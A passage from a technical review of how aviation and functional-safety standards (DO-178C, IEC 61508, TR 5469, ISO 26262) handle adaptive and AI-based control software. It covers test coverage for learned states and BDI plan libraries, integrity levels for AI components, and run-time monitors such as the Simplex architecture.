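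The classes might also be wrong. The 500-foot limit appears in both the requirement and the code, but nothing in the learning rule marks where good behaviour ends. Suppose a control loop is stable as long as the product of two learned gains stays below 1. One class might cover first gains from 1.0 to 1.2 and second gains from 0.8 to 1.0. The loop is stable at the lowest values, where the product is 0.8, but unstable at the highest, where it is 1.2. A single test from that class could therefore give a misleading result. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that defining useful classes takes detailed knowledge of both the application and the computer it runs on.

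### The objectives that adaptation makes harder

Wilkinson and colleagues worked through DO-178C's objectives for their trigger-based flight controller. They set out the purpose of each objective, any added difficulty and possible remedies, but did not finish the exercise. They found these tasks harder:

| Task | Why adaptation makes it harder |
|---|---|
| Breaking system requirements down into software requirements | Stability, and the assurance that learning will settle, may get lost along the way |
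| Showing that requirements and code are verifiable | Testers cannot try every configuration the controller may reach |
| Tracing requirements to code | The links cannot show that the behaviour is complete or rule out unintended functions |
| Predicting expected test results | The correct output depends on the learned state and on whether learning has settled |
| Measuring structural coverage | Covering the code does not cover the learned states |
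| Finding the worst-case running time and memory use | Both may depend on the learned state |
| Qualifying code generators and simulators | These tools must handle behaviour that keeps changing |

Engineers can split the requirement for a landing-gear warning horn into reading a height, checking the gear and sounding an alarm. Stability is harder to break down because it depends on the whole loop of controller, actuators and aircraft, and no single low-level requirement contains it. Reducing the update rate from 80 to 40 times a second might look harmless to someone reviewing one requirement at a time and still make the loop unstable.

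The timing concern is less convincing for a controller with a fixed number of weights, because it does nearly the same arithmetic whatever their values. The concern is much stronger for networks that add neurons as they learn. Wilkinson and colleagues warn elsewhere in their report that such networks could end up with too many neurons to process in the time available.

They thought other objectives would probably be no harder, such as following coding standards, keeping separate parts of the software from interfering with one another, and producing the object code and loading it onto the target computer. They also included explaining discrepancies in test results, which seems optimistic because a tester who cannot predict the correct output has little basis for explaining why the actual output differs.

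An earlier study produced a shorter list. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, grouped the guidance in DO-178B under 25 headings and marked six as harder for adaptive systems:

- performance requirements
- software requirements, including derived ones
- the verification plan
- test cases and procedures
- the certification plan
- life-cycle data

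Jacklin rated traceability as no harder than for conventional software, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues rated it as harder. The two studies seem to have judged different things. Jacklin assessed traceability as a document, and engineers can write the links for an adaptive controller as they would for any other program, because even the line of code that updates a weight has a requirement. Wilkinson and colleagues asked whether those links prove that the behaviour is complete and free of unintended functions, which is harder to show when the system has learned state. An applicant could therefore have a complete set of links that gives a certifier much less assurance than usual.

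Jacklin also reports that some developers objected, arguing that existing methods can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin agreed that a developer can write all the documents. However, DO-178B gives no measure of whether a plan for an adaptive system is good enough, and leaves that judgement to the FAA and the engineers authorised to act for it. They had neither an earlier approval of an adaptive flight controller to compare with nor an accepted equivalent of conventional stability margins.

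Test cases are difficult to design partly because good control can prevent learning. A learning system needs varied signals to work out how the aircraft responds, and it gets few of them once it controls the aircraft well. A test may therefore give different results depending on how much the signals varied in the preceding minutes of flight. Engineers can add small disturbances to keep the learning accurate, though this makes control less steady. They can also switch learning off when errors are small, as NASA did on the F-15, but Jacklin notes that such improvised measures are hard to verify by analysis.

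*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA by Rockwell Collins and the research company SIFT, covered a wider range of software. It looked at artificial intelligence as well as adaptive control, including software that would make high-level decisions now left to pilots. It sorted the algorithms into categories and identified the certification gaps for each. Like the other two studies, it traces the problem to the assumption of complete specification. All three are desk studies, so their lists are expert judgements about where an application would run into trouble and have not been tested on an actual application.

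### A fixed agent whose plans are data

Even software that does not learn can cause problems for coverage. Many rule-based agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, in which programmers write a library of plans. Each plan specifies the goal it serves, when it applies, and its steps, some of which may set further goals. A general-purpose program called an interpreter chooses an applicable plan, carries out its steps, and usually tries another plan if that one fails.

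The interpreter can be fewer than 30 lines of pseudocode, as in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014). A few made-up plans would exercise every branch: one that succeeds, one that fails and one that does not apply. If the manufacturer treats the interpreter as the software and the plans as its data, test coverage could reach 100 per cent before anyone has loaded the plans the aircraft will use.

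DO-178C partly closes this gap with objectives for parameter data items, which are files that influence a program's behaviour without changing its code. Developers must show that such a file is correct and complete, and that they have verified every element. For a plan library, this would mean checking every plan. But it would not show which sequences of plans the tests had exercised, and much of an agent's behaviour depends on those sequences.

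*How to Soar with CSP* (O'Halloran, 2008) divides the certification of aircraft agents written in Soar, a rule-based language, into validating that the agent is safe and verifying its implementation. Test coverage of the Soar interpreter helps only with verifying the implementation.

Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how many courses of action a BDI agent can take. In their smallest example, every goal has two applicable plans, and every plan above the bottom layer sets two sub-goals. With one layer of goals, the agent can succeed in two ways, one for each plan. With two layers it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, because it chooses one of two plans and then achieves each of two sub-goals in one of two ways. With three layers it has 2 × 8 × 8 = 128. The three-layer agent contains 42 plans and 62 actions, which is small for a practical system.

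These figures leave out recovery from failure. One of their examples is an agent that wants to get home, walks to the station and finds that the trains are delayed. It may then decide to take a bus, but it starts from the station, so the same bus plan now begins in a different situation. Once the agent can switch plans after a failure, the numbers grow enormously:

| Layers of goals | Successful courses without recovery | Successful courses with recovery |
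|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | about 6.3 × 10¹² |

The three-layer agent can also fail in about 1.8 × 10¹³ ways. Running every course of action, successful or not, would take nearly 800 years at a thousand per second.

Recovery also makes the agent far more reliable, so removing it to simplify testing would be a bad trade-off. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the effect for a larger three-layer agent with three plans for each goal and three sub-goals for each plan. If each action had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the agent would fail to achieve its main goal 72 per cent of the time without recovery and 0.81 per cent of the time with it.

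Many of the counted courses involve an unlikely number of failures. Winikoff and Cranefield found 2,946 courses for the two-layer agent, of which 426 had no more than two failed actions. That is still more than 50 times the eight courses in which nothing fails. Their calculation also assumes that every goal in a layer has the same number of plans, which is rarely true of real agents.

A more serious objection is that DO-178C never requires developers to test every path through a program. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) repeated the analysis for branch coverage, which requires tests to take each branch at least once and is close to the Level B measure. For branch coverage, the three-layer agent needed only 141 tests. An ordinary program with 62 statements would need at most 62 tests, or 122 with a typical proportion of error handlers. The agent was harder to test in most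 comparisons, but at one of the four sizes an ordinary program with error handlers could need more tests.

Winikoff regards branch coverage as a minimum and notes the argument for testing all paths when a system's behaviour depends on its history. The same small agent might therefore need a handful of tests if its plans count as data, 141 if they count as code, or about 25 trillion if every path must be tested. Running 141 tests is feasible and checks the agent much better than covering the interpreter alone, so a certifier would have good reason to insist that plans count as code.

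### What the supplements on models and formal methods repair

The supplements to DO-178C widen the kinds of evidence that developers can use. Under DO-331, which covers model-based development, a model can serve as the high-level or low-level requirements. An example is a block diagram that engineers can run on a desktop computer. DO-331 also gives guidance on simulating the model and requires developers to measure how much of it their checks have covered. DO-333 lets developers use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests. Cofer notes that formal methods no longer count as an "alternate method", so developers need not argue for them from scratch on every project.

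For an adaptive controller, a model can supply expected outputs that a tester could not work out by hand. Engineers load the same weights into the model and the flight software, give both the same inputs and compare the outputs. But agreement shows only that the programmers implemented the learning rule faithfully. If the rule leads to harmful weights, both the model and the software will produce them. Simulating the model together with the aircraft can reveal some of those cases. Jacklin notes that engineers usually need a detailed simulation to find a learning speed that is fast enough without causing oscillation.

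Formal methods can examine far more states than testing can. Cofer describes their use on the software that manages windows on a cockpit display. Engineers translated 563 required properties from English into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually be true, and independent reviewers checked the translations. A model checker, which searches all possible states of a model for violations, then found 98 errors. The largest of the five parts had about 1.5 × 10³⁷ states, so the number of classes alone, 10¹⁰, would not rule out formal analysis.

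The display software moves between separate states according to fixed rules, whereas a controller's weights vary continuously and their effect depends on the aircraft's aerodynamics. DO-333 requires developers to describe and justify every assumption in the analysis. It also requires the analysis method to be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Even a sound proof depends on its assumptions about the aircraft, and severe damage may invalidate those assumptions.

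According to Cofer, formal analysis may replace unit tests and structural coverage if developers show four things:

- The analysis completely covers each requirement.
- The set of requirements is complete.
- The analysis detects unexpected dependencies between data.
- The analysis detects code that can never run or that someone has deactivated.

The second condition is the hardest for adaptive software to meet, because nobody has a complete set of requirements for unforeseen damage. Engineers can therefore use DO-333 to solve the coverage problem only where they have already specified the requirements completely.

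Fixed agents are better candidates because their plans are finite and reviewers can read them. O'Halloran restricted Soar to a subset designed for formal analysis and built a formal model of that subset, aiming to divide certification into small steps that a machine could check. In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield still considered formal methods for agents not ready for real applications.

### Two techniques that did not exist

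Wilkinson and colleagues argued for certification within the existing framework, writing that "no major change need be contemplated". In the same report, they listed two techniques that the approach needs but that were unknown at the time. One would divide the learned states into a manageable number of equivalence classes. The other would measure how completely engineers had verified those states, as structural coverage does for code.

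The conclusion is correct about the regulations. They do not mention MC/DC, and DO-178C is only one accepted means of complying with them. The FAA can add requirements for a particular project through an issue paper, and EASA has an equivalent. Either authority could ask for a measure of learned-state coverage without changing the law.

The argument is less convincing for DO-178C itself. An applicant whose tests achieve full MC/DC has met the coverage objective as written, even if every test used the same learned state. To close that gap, someone would have to define a new measure, decide how much coverage is enough, and persuade the authorities and industry to accept it. Agreement can be slow. Cofer records that the committee revising DO-178B began in 2005 and planned to finish in 2008, but DO-178C did not appear until 2011.

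A proof that covered every learned state within the permitted range could make the two techniques less important, because engineers would not need to choose a sample or measure its quality. Wilkinson and colleagues rely heavily on such proofs, and suggest using formal proofs to verify every path through the program. But they say this would not be adequate for MC/DC, and that engineers would still need a way to measure coverage of the learned states. They also found gaps in the tools for showing that the object code on the aircraft's computer meets its requirements and finishes its calculations on time. A proof about the model might therefore not hold for the code that runs on the aircraft.

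Wilkinson and colleagues recommended trying their approach on a real adaptive system, from analysis through to flight test. Until someone completes such a trial, their conclusion is best read as a claim that the rules could accommodate adaptive systems, because the methods needed to certify those systems under the rules were still incomplete.

### Later attempts to extend the approach

Pyrgies (2020), in *Towards DO-178C certification of adaptive learning UAV agents*, later proposed an agent for a drone that would neutralise rogue drones near civil airports. The agent would learn from experience within a cognitive architecture, a general framework for reasoning, memory and learning. Pyrgies claimed that such an agent could be certified under the existing DO-178C process, using the supplements DO-331 and DO-333 and a tool qualified under DO-330, the companion document on software tools. The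 plan was to build the drone, test it in the field and finish a doctoral dissertation by the end of 2022. The paper reports no results, so it is not evidence that the approach works.

Other researchers have separated learning from operation. In *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues encoded pilots' checklists for a Soar agent, which learned offline the best way to work through them. They formally verified new rules before the agent used them. One property to verify was that the agent checks every item. Neogi and Holbrook (2021) applied a related method to a remotely operated air-cargo example and formally verified the rules and strategies the system had learned.

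This arrangement suits DO-178C much better than continuous learning does, because each verified set of rules is a fixed version that engineers can trace and test. However, the agent cannot use a new rule during the flight in which it discovers the need for one. It could improve an airline's procedures over several months, but it could not learn to compensate for sudden damage during the same flight, as adaptive flight control is meant to.

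*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, June 2026) proposes applying the same discipline to the written instructions of AI systems. Zietsman accepts that DO-178C's form of tracing does not work for such systems, because nobody can derive a neural network's behaviour from its requirements as a programmer derives code. But the documents that instruct an AI agent, such as the standing prompt for a language model, are fixed text that a reviewer can check. Zietsman argues that each claim in such a document should link to a way of verifying it, and that the document should state when it stops being valid.

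The idea of an expiry condition comes from DO-330. A qualified software tool keeps its qualification in a new operating environment only if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. Zietsman looked for similar conditions in 34 documents that govern AI agents and found none. On a seven-point scale for completeness, 32 of the 34 scored below 3.5.

Those scores are weak evidence of a safety problem, because Zietsman designed the scale and acknowledges that using it to find a gap is circular. No data yet link low scores to failures in operation. The absence of expiry conditions is more persuasive, since all five AI models used as raters agreed on it and checking for it requires little judgement. Zietsman also accepts that a complete document cannot control what an unpredictable system does when it runs. For an autonomous aircraft, this kind of tracing could improve the written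 instructions at the top of the chain, but certifiers would need other evidence that the aircraft follows them.

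## Integrity levels and listed techniques under IEC 61508

DO-178C sets objectives and mostly leaves developers to choose how to meet them. IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, goes further, with tables that grade each design, programming and testing technique at each safety integrity level (SIL). One line in those tables concerns artificial intelligence, and engineers often read it as a ban.

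### The four grades

The final draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), defines the grades as follows:

| Grade | Meaning | What a developer must do to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| HR | Highly recommended | Explain during safety planning why the project will not use the technique, and get the assessor's agreement |
| R | Recommended, less strongly than HR | No set procedure |
| --- | No recommendation for or against | Nothing |
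| NR | Positively not recommended | Explain during safety planning why the project will use the technique, and get the assessor's agreement |

Grades usually rise with the SIL. Formal proof, for example, has no recommendation at SIL 1, is recommended at SIL 2 and 3, and is highly recommended at SIL 4. Some techniques are alternatives, so a developer needs only one of them. For example, to handle remaining software faults, a team could have several groups write the same function separately and compare the results, or write a second version that runs only if the first one's answer fails a check.

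IEC states that no formula can give the right combination for every application, and that choosing techniques from the tables does not by itself guarantee the required integrity. Assessors should also consider whether the chosen methods complement one another and whether the developers fully understand them.

### Two techniques with a negative grade

The table for software architecture includes these lines:

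| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | --- | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | --- | NR | NR | NR |
| Graceful degradation | R | R | HR | HR |
| Safety bag (an independent monitor) | --- | R | R | R |

The 1997 tables have about 120 lines, and only the first two shown here are graded NR at any level. The 2010 edition kept the NR grades for both, as Braband and Schäbe note in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

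Part 7 of the standard describes each technique. In the 2000 text, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), the entry on AI covers forecasting faults, correcting them, and supporting maintenance and supervision. The AI's rules are expected to come directly from the specifications, so that engineers can check the rules against them. The entry's two references are a 1986 conference paper and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that reason with explicit rules. The entry was evidently not written with neural networks trained on data in mind.

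Such a system might detect that one pressure sensor on a tank reads differently from two others, attribute the difference to drift, and substitute a corrected reading so that the plant can keep running. A simpler safety function would shut off the inflow.

The description is surprisingly favourable for a technique with a negative grade, calling AI support "very efficient" and suggesting that it could help engineers avoid some common specification faults. The only hint of an objection is a cross-reference to a warning about error-correcting codes, which add spare bits to data so that a computer can repair it. According to the warning, safety systems should normally discard faulty data because only a predetermined fraction of errors can be corrected properly. A code designed to repair one wrong bit may turn a word with two wrong bits into a different word that looks valid. An expert system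 could make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale, and a wrong repair might leave no sign that anything had failed. Braband and Schäbe raise a related objection, that AI used this way would make the control system unpredictable.

Dynamic reconfiguration means moving software from failed hardware to hardware that still works. It is hard to separate from graceful degradation, in which a system drops less important functions to keep the critical ones. Graceful degradation is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. In Part 7's example of it, the hardware that normally logs errors takes over control after the control hardware fails, which is also a reconfiguration. The standard may be meant to allow changes that designers planned in advance and discourage those that the system would work out for itself, but the text does not make that distinction.

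### Does the standard ban AI?

In the 2010 edition, the "not recommended" rating for AI above SIL 1 applies to AI that corrects faults. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the common but overly broad reading that the rating applies to AI in general. Braband and Schäbe point out that AI built into the control system as its normal function is a feature of that system and does not react to a fault in it. A developer may still use a technique rated "not recommended" if the assessor accepts the reasons.

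Part 7 also gives some evidence that IEC 61508 was not written to exclude AI from every role. The standard recommends the safety bag at SIL 2 to 4, and the only reference Part 7 gives for it is a conference paper on using AI techniques to improve software safety.

Braband and Schäbe are right about the wording, but their reading implies that the standard's drafters distrusted AI as a repair mechanism more than AI in charge of the whole function. That is unlikely. More likely, nobody writing in the 1990s expected a developer to propose AI for the whole function. An assessor could reasonably be just as cautious about that use, even though the table doesn't require it.

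The standard's general requirements are a bigger obstacle than the two entries. Under the 1997 text, developers must check that the verification team can read each software module and that later verifiers can test it. They must also verify that application data has correct values. If a trained network's weights count as application data, developers have to show that each weight is correct, but nobody knows what the correct value of any single weight is.

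Other requirements in IEC 61508 are also hard to apply to software that learns in service. Developers must protect every modifiable parameter against erroneous values and unauthorised changes, but the designers of an adaptive controller authorise its learning rule without having seen the values it will produce. The rules on modification are even harder to apply. IEC 61508 highly recommends an impact analysis for every change at all levels, and revalidation of the complete system at SIL 3 and 4. This would be impractical if each of the F-15's 80 weight updates a second counted as a modification. If updates do not count, the software's behaviour can change without triggering any of these checks. All these problems would remain if the entry on AI were deleted.

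### How railways and cars handled the question

The European railway standard EN 50128 adapted the tables of IEC 61508 and kept both entries. Its successor, EN 50716, broadened the first to "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", so a railway supplier cannot argue, as Braband and Schäbe do for IEC 61508, that the entry covers only fault correction.

The broader wording also caused misunderstandings. In April 2026 CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, circulated a draft amendment, *Railway Applications*, to clarify that the table applies to software that runs on the railway and does not directly cover support tools, such as an AI program that drafts test cases. The draft adds no technical requirements, and the committee declined to relax the existing ones because methods for verifying AI were still immature.

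The draft describes the same traceability and test coverage problems that arise under DO-178C, and adds that the training data probably omit some possible inputs. But building the model and writing the training algorithm are ordinary software engineering, so if the function has a SIL, developers must follow IEC 61508's normal requirements for both.

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, took another course. Analog Devices found no mention of AI in its first edition and reasoned that carmakers should in theory fall back on IEC 61508, although they already seemed to be using AI widely. The industry instead wrote additional standards. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the work now divides as follows:

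- ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and systematic faults.
- ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where a system is unsafe although nothing in it has broken.
- ISO/PAS 8800 adds safety requirements for the AI itself, and developers use it together with the other two.

The second category is the most useful addition for learned software. A camera system might miss a pedestrian in low sunlight even though the camera, the computer and the code all work as designed. IEC 61508 does not obviously cover this kind of error, but carmakers have a standard written for it.

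ISO/PAS 8800 also treats the list of requirements as unfinished. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers derive AI safety requirements from sources including a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. Its worked example is software that detects whether a car is still inside the area where it may drive itself. Leaving the list open is more realistic than assuming a complete specification, but a carmaker will discover some of the requirements only after release.

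### Can an AI component have a SIL?

A SIL claim combines a calculated failure rate for random hardware faults with graded techniques against systematic faults. Engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failures, but IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition's general part, lets them claim the target rate if they have met all the requirements. That claim depends on a suitable list of requirements, and there is no agreed list for trained networks.

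Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, argued in 2020 that an AI system can need a safety integrity level (SIL) like any other control system. The hazard analysis treats a control system as a black box and considers only what would happen if it went wrong. A nursing robot that carries patients would need a SIL whatever technology it used, while an assistance system that a person can always override normally would not.

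Their more controversial proposal is to meet the SIL by counting a machine learning model's errors toward the permitted rate of random failures. They regard machine learning as statistical curve fitting, like drawing a straight line through a set of points but far more complicated, so a fitted model has a probability of error. If a function is allowed to fail dangerously 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the designers might allow half of that for the hardware and half for the AI's mistakes.

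They illustrate the idea with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement. The measurements in each group follow a normal distribution, and the system calls everything above a boundary z "right". If the left group has mean m and standard deviation σ, the chance of misclassifying a left object is

1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the left group has a mean of 0, the right group has a mean of 10, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary is 5. The chance of an error is then about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per object. That sounds very good, but a system that sorts one object a second would make about one error every thousand hours. If every error were dangerous, the rate would be 100 times too high even for SIL 1.

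The system also has to learn the means and standard deviations from examples. With 50 examples, an estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by about 10 per cent. If the true value is 1.1 instead of 1, errors become nearly ten times as frequent. Braband and Schäbe call this an academic example because it is unusually easy: the designers already know that the distributions are normal.

The proposal's main weakness is that it describes the network's failures as random. A frozen network that misreads a certain image will misread it every time, in every copy, until someone retrains it. IEC 61508 classes this as a systematic failure, and the distinction changes the probability that redundant channels fail together. Two independent hardware channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together about once in a million, but two copies of a network with the same failure rate will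 fail together once in 1,000 if they receive the same image.

An error rate can still be meaningful, because difficult images turn up with some frequency in any given environment, but it applies only to that environment. Braband and Schäbe accept this, and require that the training environment be typical and that all copies of the system be similar and work in similar surroundings. Software that keeps learning in service doesn't meet the similarity requirement, because each copy has its own history.

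They thought a record of safe operation would be too hard to collect, because SIL 1 would require 3 million failure-free hours and SIL 4 would require 300 million. An assessor would therefore have to examine the model itself, which is easy for the sorting example and very hard for a large network. In 2020 they knew of no published, complete safety argument for any AI application.

A SIL belongs to a whole safety function, so strictly speaking no component has one, whether or not it contains AI. According to the 2025 draft, the standard gives no final SIL statement for part of a safety function. A component can have a systematic capability, a rating from 1 to 4 of how well its development guards against systematic faults. The dispute is over what evidence would justify such a rating for an AI component.

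### Classes of technology and levels of use

ISO and the IEC addressed that question in January 2024 with a technical report, TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report gives guidance and contains no binding requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I is technology that developers can build and review under existing safety standards.
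- Class II is technology for which existing standards are not enough, but for which developers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
- Class III is technology for which no adequate methods are known.

One product can contain several classes. The ordinary code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. The report then sets out an example scheme for how the AI is used:

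| Level | Use of the AI | When it may learn |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | During development only |
| A2 | In the safety system, but without automatic decisions, as in some diagnostics | During development only |
| B1 | Only as a development tool, for a function that can make decisions automatically | During development only |
| B2 | Only as a development tool, for a function that cannot | During development only |
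| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | During development only |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Also during operation |

This scheme excludes an adaptive controller that performs a safety function, because the controller belongs at level A1 and learns during operation. The report explains that continuous learning gradually moves a system's behaviour away from what engineers tested.

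The classes are a sensible way to organise the discussion, but they settle few cases. Whether a network belongs to Class II or Class III depends on whether suitable methods exist for its application, and a developer and an assessor are most likely to disagree about that.

An annex to TR 5469 reviews the technique tables of the 2010 edition line by line and concludes that most of the techniques apply, at least to the conventional parts of an AI system. But it describes stateless design, in which software keeps no memory of earlier events, as inappropriate for AI. According to the annex, developers also probably could not define every case of a requirement such as "detect all pedestrians"; they might miss a person in a wheelchair, for example.

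The annex reports that both entries with negative grades are under review. For adaptive systems, its comment on dynamic reconfiguration matters more than its comments on the AI entry. It suggests that a robot changing its weights as it learns could count as dynamic reconfiguration, and it distinguishes this from regular updates managed by the manufacturer. On that reading, an adaptive controller at SIL 2 or above would need a special justification even if it were not labelled as AI.

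*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) criticises TR 5469 using the example of adaptive flight control. TR 5469 describes AI as a model, which contains knowledge, combined with an algorithm that uses this knowledge to produce an output such as a prediction. The report treats the algorithm as similar to a software library, with no safety role of its own, so developers can often handle it under IEC 61508. Ladkin contrasts this with the F-15, where the neural network was part of the controller and a wrong command could cause harm directly. He concludes that the report's architecture does not fit adaptive controllers, and that its publication leaves their safety without adequate treatment in electrotechnical standards.

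Some of the criticism is overstated. Ladkin calls the difference between predicting and commanding "irreconcilable", but acknowledges that the report mentions prediction only as an example of an output. Ladkin also complains that the report does not define "model" or "algorithm". The published version defines an AI model, but not an algorithm. The objection about the safety role is stronger, because a developer who followed the report's description could apply ordinary software checks to the most dangerous part of an adaptive controller. The scheme of usage levels also supports Ladkin's conclusion, since it includes no level for such a controller.

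### The third edition and its companion

The 2025 draft of the third edition adds these classes to IEC 61508. It applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software when combined with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It makes no such provision for Class III, but a note allows the SIL concept to apply to hardware running software of any class. A supplier could therefore assign a SIL to the computer that runs a neural network without making any claim about the network.

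The technique tables remain a binding part of the draft. The final version's list of main changes to the software part includes formal methods, regression testing and support tools (IEC, 2026). It does not mention the entry on AI fault correction, so the review announced in TR 5469 may not have changed the grades.

The draft's provision for Class II depends on TS 22440, which is to replace guidance with requirements. BSI, the British standards body, describes the scope of TS 22440 as unchanged from the original document. According to ISO/IEC, work on the part containing the requirements began in May 2024, and the part containing worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. If the third edition appears in early 2027 as expected, it may refer developers of Class II software to an incomplete specification.

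## Limiting what the autonomous function may do

Engineers who cannot certify a complex function may still be able to certify a simple monitor and a simple fallback around it. They develop both to the level required for the hazard, and let the complex function act only while the monitor detects that the aircraft is inside checked limits. IEC 61508's safety bag works this way, as did the disengagement limits on NASA's F-15. Engineers can also restrict the function itself so that in service it only selects from responses they worked out before approval. The few systems in service that can take over from a pilot rely mainly on decisions fixed in advance.

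### A simple controller that guards a complex one

The guarded arrangement is usually called the Simplex architecture, which dates from 1998. Lui Sha, one of its inventors, explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Sha supposes that engineers can prove a slow program correct but cannot prove a much faster one. They let the fast program work through a small verified component that allows it to move items in the list but not to add, delete or alter them. The component then checks that the items are in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does. For a million items, the check takes 999,999 comparisons, whereas bubble sort, Sha's slow program, may need about 500 billion.

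Sorting is an unusually easy case because anyone can define a correct answer. Simplex checks where a command would take the aircraft, since nobody can define the one correct movement of an elevator in gusty air. It allows even a poor command if the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state. If the command might take the aircraft beyond recovery, the simple controller takes over.

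The limit has to leave room for the recovery. Take an aircraft that is descending at speed v, with a fallback that needs t seconds to react and then pulls up with acceleration a. The height it uses before it levels off is

h = v·t + v²/(2a)

An aircraft descending at 50 metres per second, with a one-second delay and an upward acceleration of 10 m/s², needs 50 + 125 = 175 metres to stop its descent. At twice the speed it needs 600 metres. The monitor must take over at that height, even though the aircraft is still flying normally. For a full flight controller, engineers can use the Lyapunov method that NASA used for the F-15. They find a quantity V that always falls while the simple controller is active, and let the complex controller act as long as V stays below a limit c.

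Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example in service. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. He also describes an autopilot certified to Level A that takes steering commands from a guidance system too complex to certify above Level C.

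The architecture depends on three conditions. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the switch or the simple controller, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work correctly under every fault the designers assumed. The last condition is hard to meet in adaptive flight control, because severe damage may shrink or eliminate the region from which the simple controller can recover.

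### Rushby's proposal to certify at run time

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, applied similar reasoning to certification. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), he argued that if software changes after approval, some of the checking has to happen after approval too. A companion paper, *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, makes the same case for software that takes over in rare emergencies.

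Rushby would write the safety argument as a set of theorems of the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the design S satisfies the requirement R. For an adaptive controller, the assumptions might be that at least two airspeed sensors work and that every learned gain lies within its range, and R might be that the aircraft stays stable. Engineers prove the theorem before approval, and monitors check the assumptions in flight.

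Some assumptions are impossible to check directly. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements after its air data unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure relied on the assumption that at most one would be faulty. To check that assumption, a monitor would have had to recognise faulty accelerometers, which was the original problem. For such cases Rushby suggests recording how the software behaves during testing and watching for departures from that record. An unfamiliar pattern may only mean that the tests missed a harmless situation, so he would often have the system only log it. Software that learns would set off these warnings all the time, since it is meant to behave in ways that did not occur in testing.

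He puts more weight on monitoring safety directly, and gives the example of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared the job of pumping fuel between tanks. The system had put one in charge because it rated that one the healthier of the two, but that computer could not send the correct commands it was generating. A separate device detected the low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed.

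A monitor built from the fuel computers' own requirements would have missed this, because the requirements were at fault. Rushby would take the properties to monitor from the safety argument for the whole aircraft, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel among the tanks. A monitor can only enforce properties that fail at an identifiable moment. It can enforce "the pumps run at least once an hour" but not "the pumps will eventually move fuel", because the second sets no deadline.

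Rushby admits that "runtime certification" is a provocative name, but he would keep the pre-deployment checks. An authority would still make its formal finding before the first flight, but that finding would depend on conditions that the monitors check in flight.

### Five safety objectives for an adaptive controller

Wilkinson and colleagues drew on Rushby's work when they set out what an adaptive flight controller must achieve at the level of the whole system:

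| Objective | Examples of how designers could meet it |
|---|---|
| Ensure during development that the controller is stable and its learning settles | State the assumptions, limit the learned values and the time to settle, prove stability, specify what happens after an alarm |
| Ensure the same in operation | Limit inputs and learned values in real time, and trigger recovery if stability is lost, an assumption fails or computing capacity runs short |
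| Let the adaptive part control the aircraft only when appropriate | Engage it on evidence from systems that monitor the aircraft's health or the network's confidence |
| Avoid dangerous jolts when it engages or disengages | Fade from one controller to the other, and let learning begin before engagement |
| Prevent it from learning noise or drifting away from a good solution | Allow learning only when the aircraft's responses contain useful information |

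The two objectives on stability divide the work much as Rushby does, between proof beforehand and monitoring afterwards. The fade is simple to write down. If u₁ is the conventional command and u₂ the adaptive one, the controller sends

u = (1 − s)·u₁ + s·u₂

and raises s from 0 to 1 over, say, two seconds. However, two controllers that are each stable can be unstable when blended, so the fade needs a proof of its own.

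The last two objectives also conflict somewhat. Learning before engagement gives the adaptive part a better starting point, but the rule against learning noise would stop that learning in smooth cruise, so the controller may have learned almost nothing when a failure occurs.

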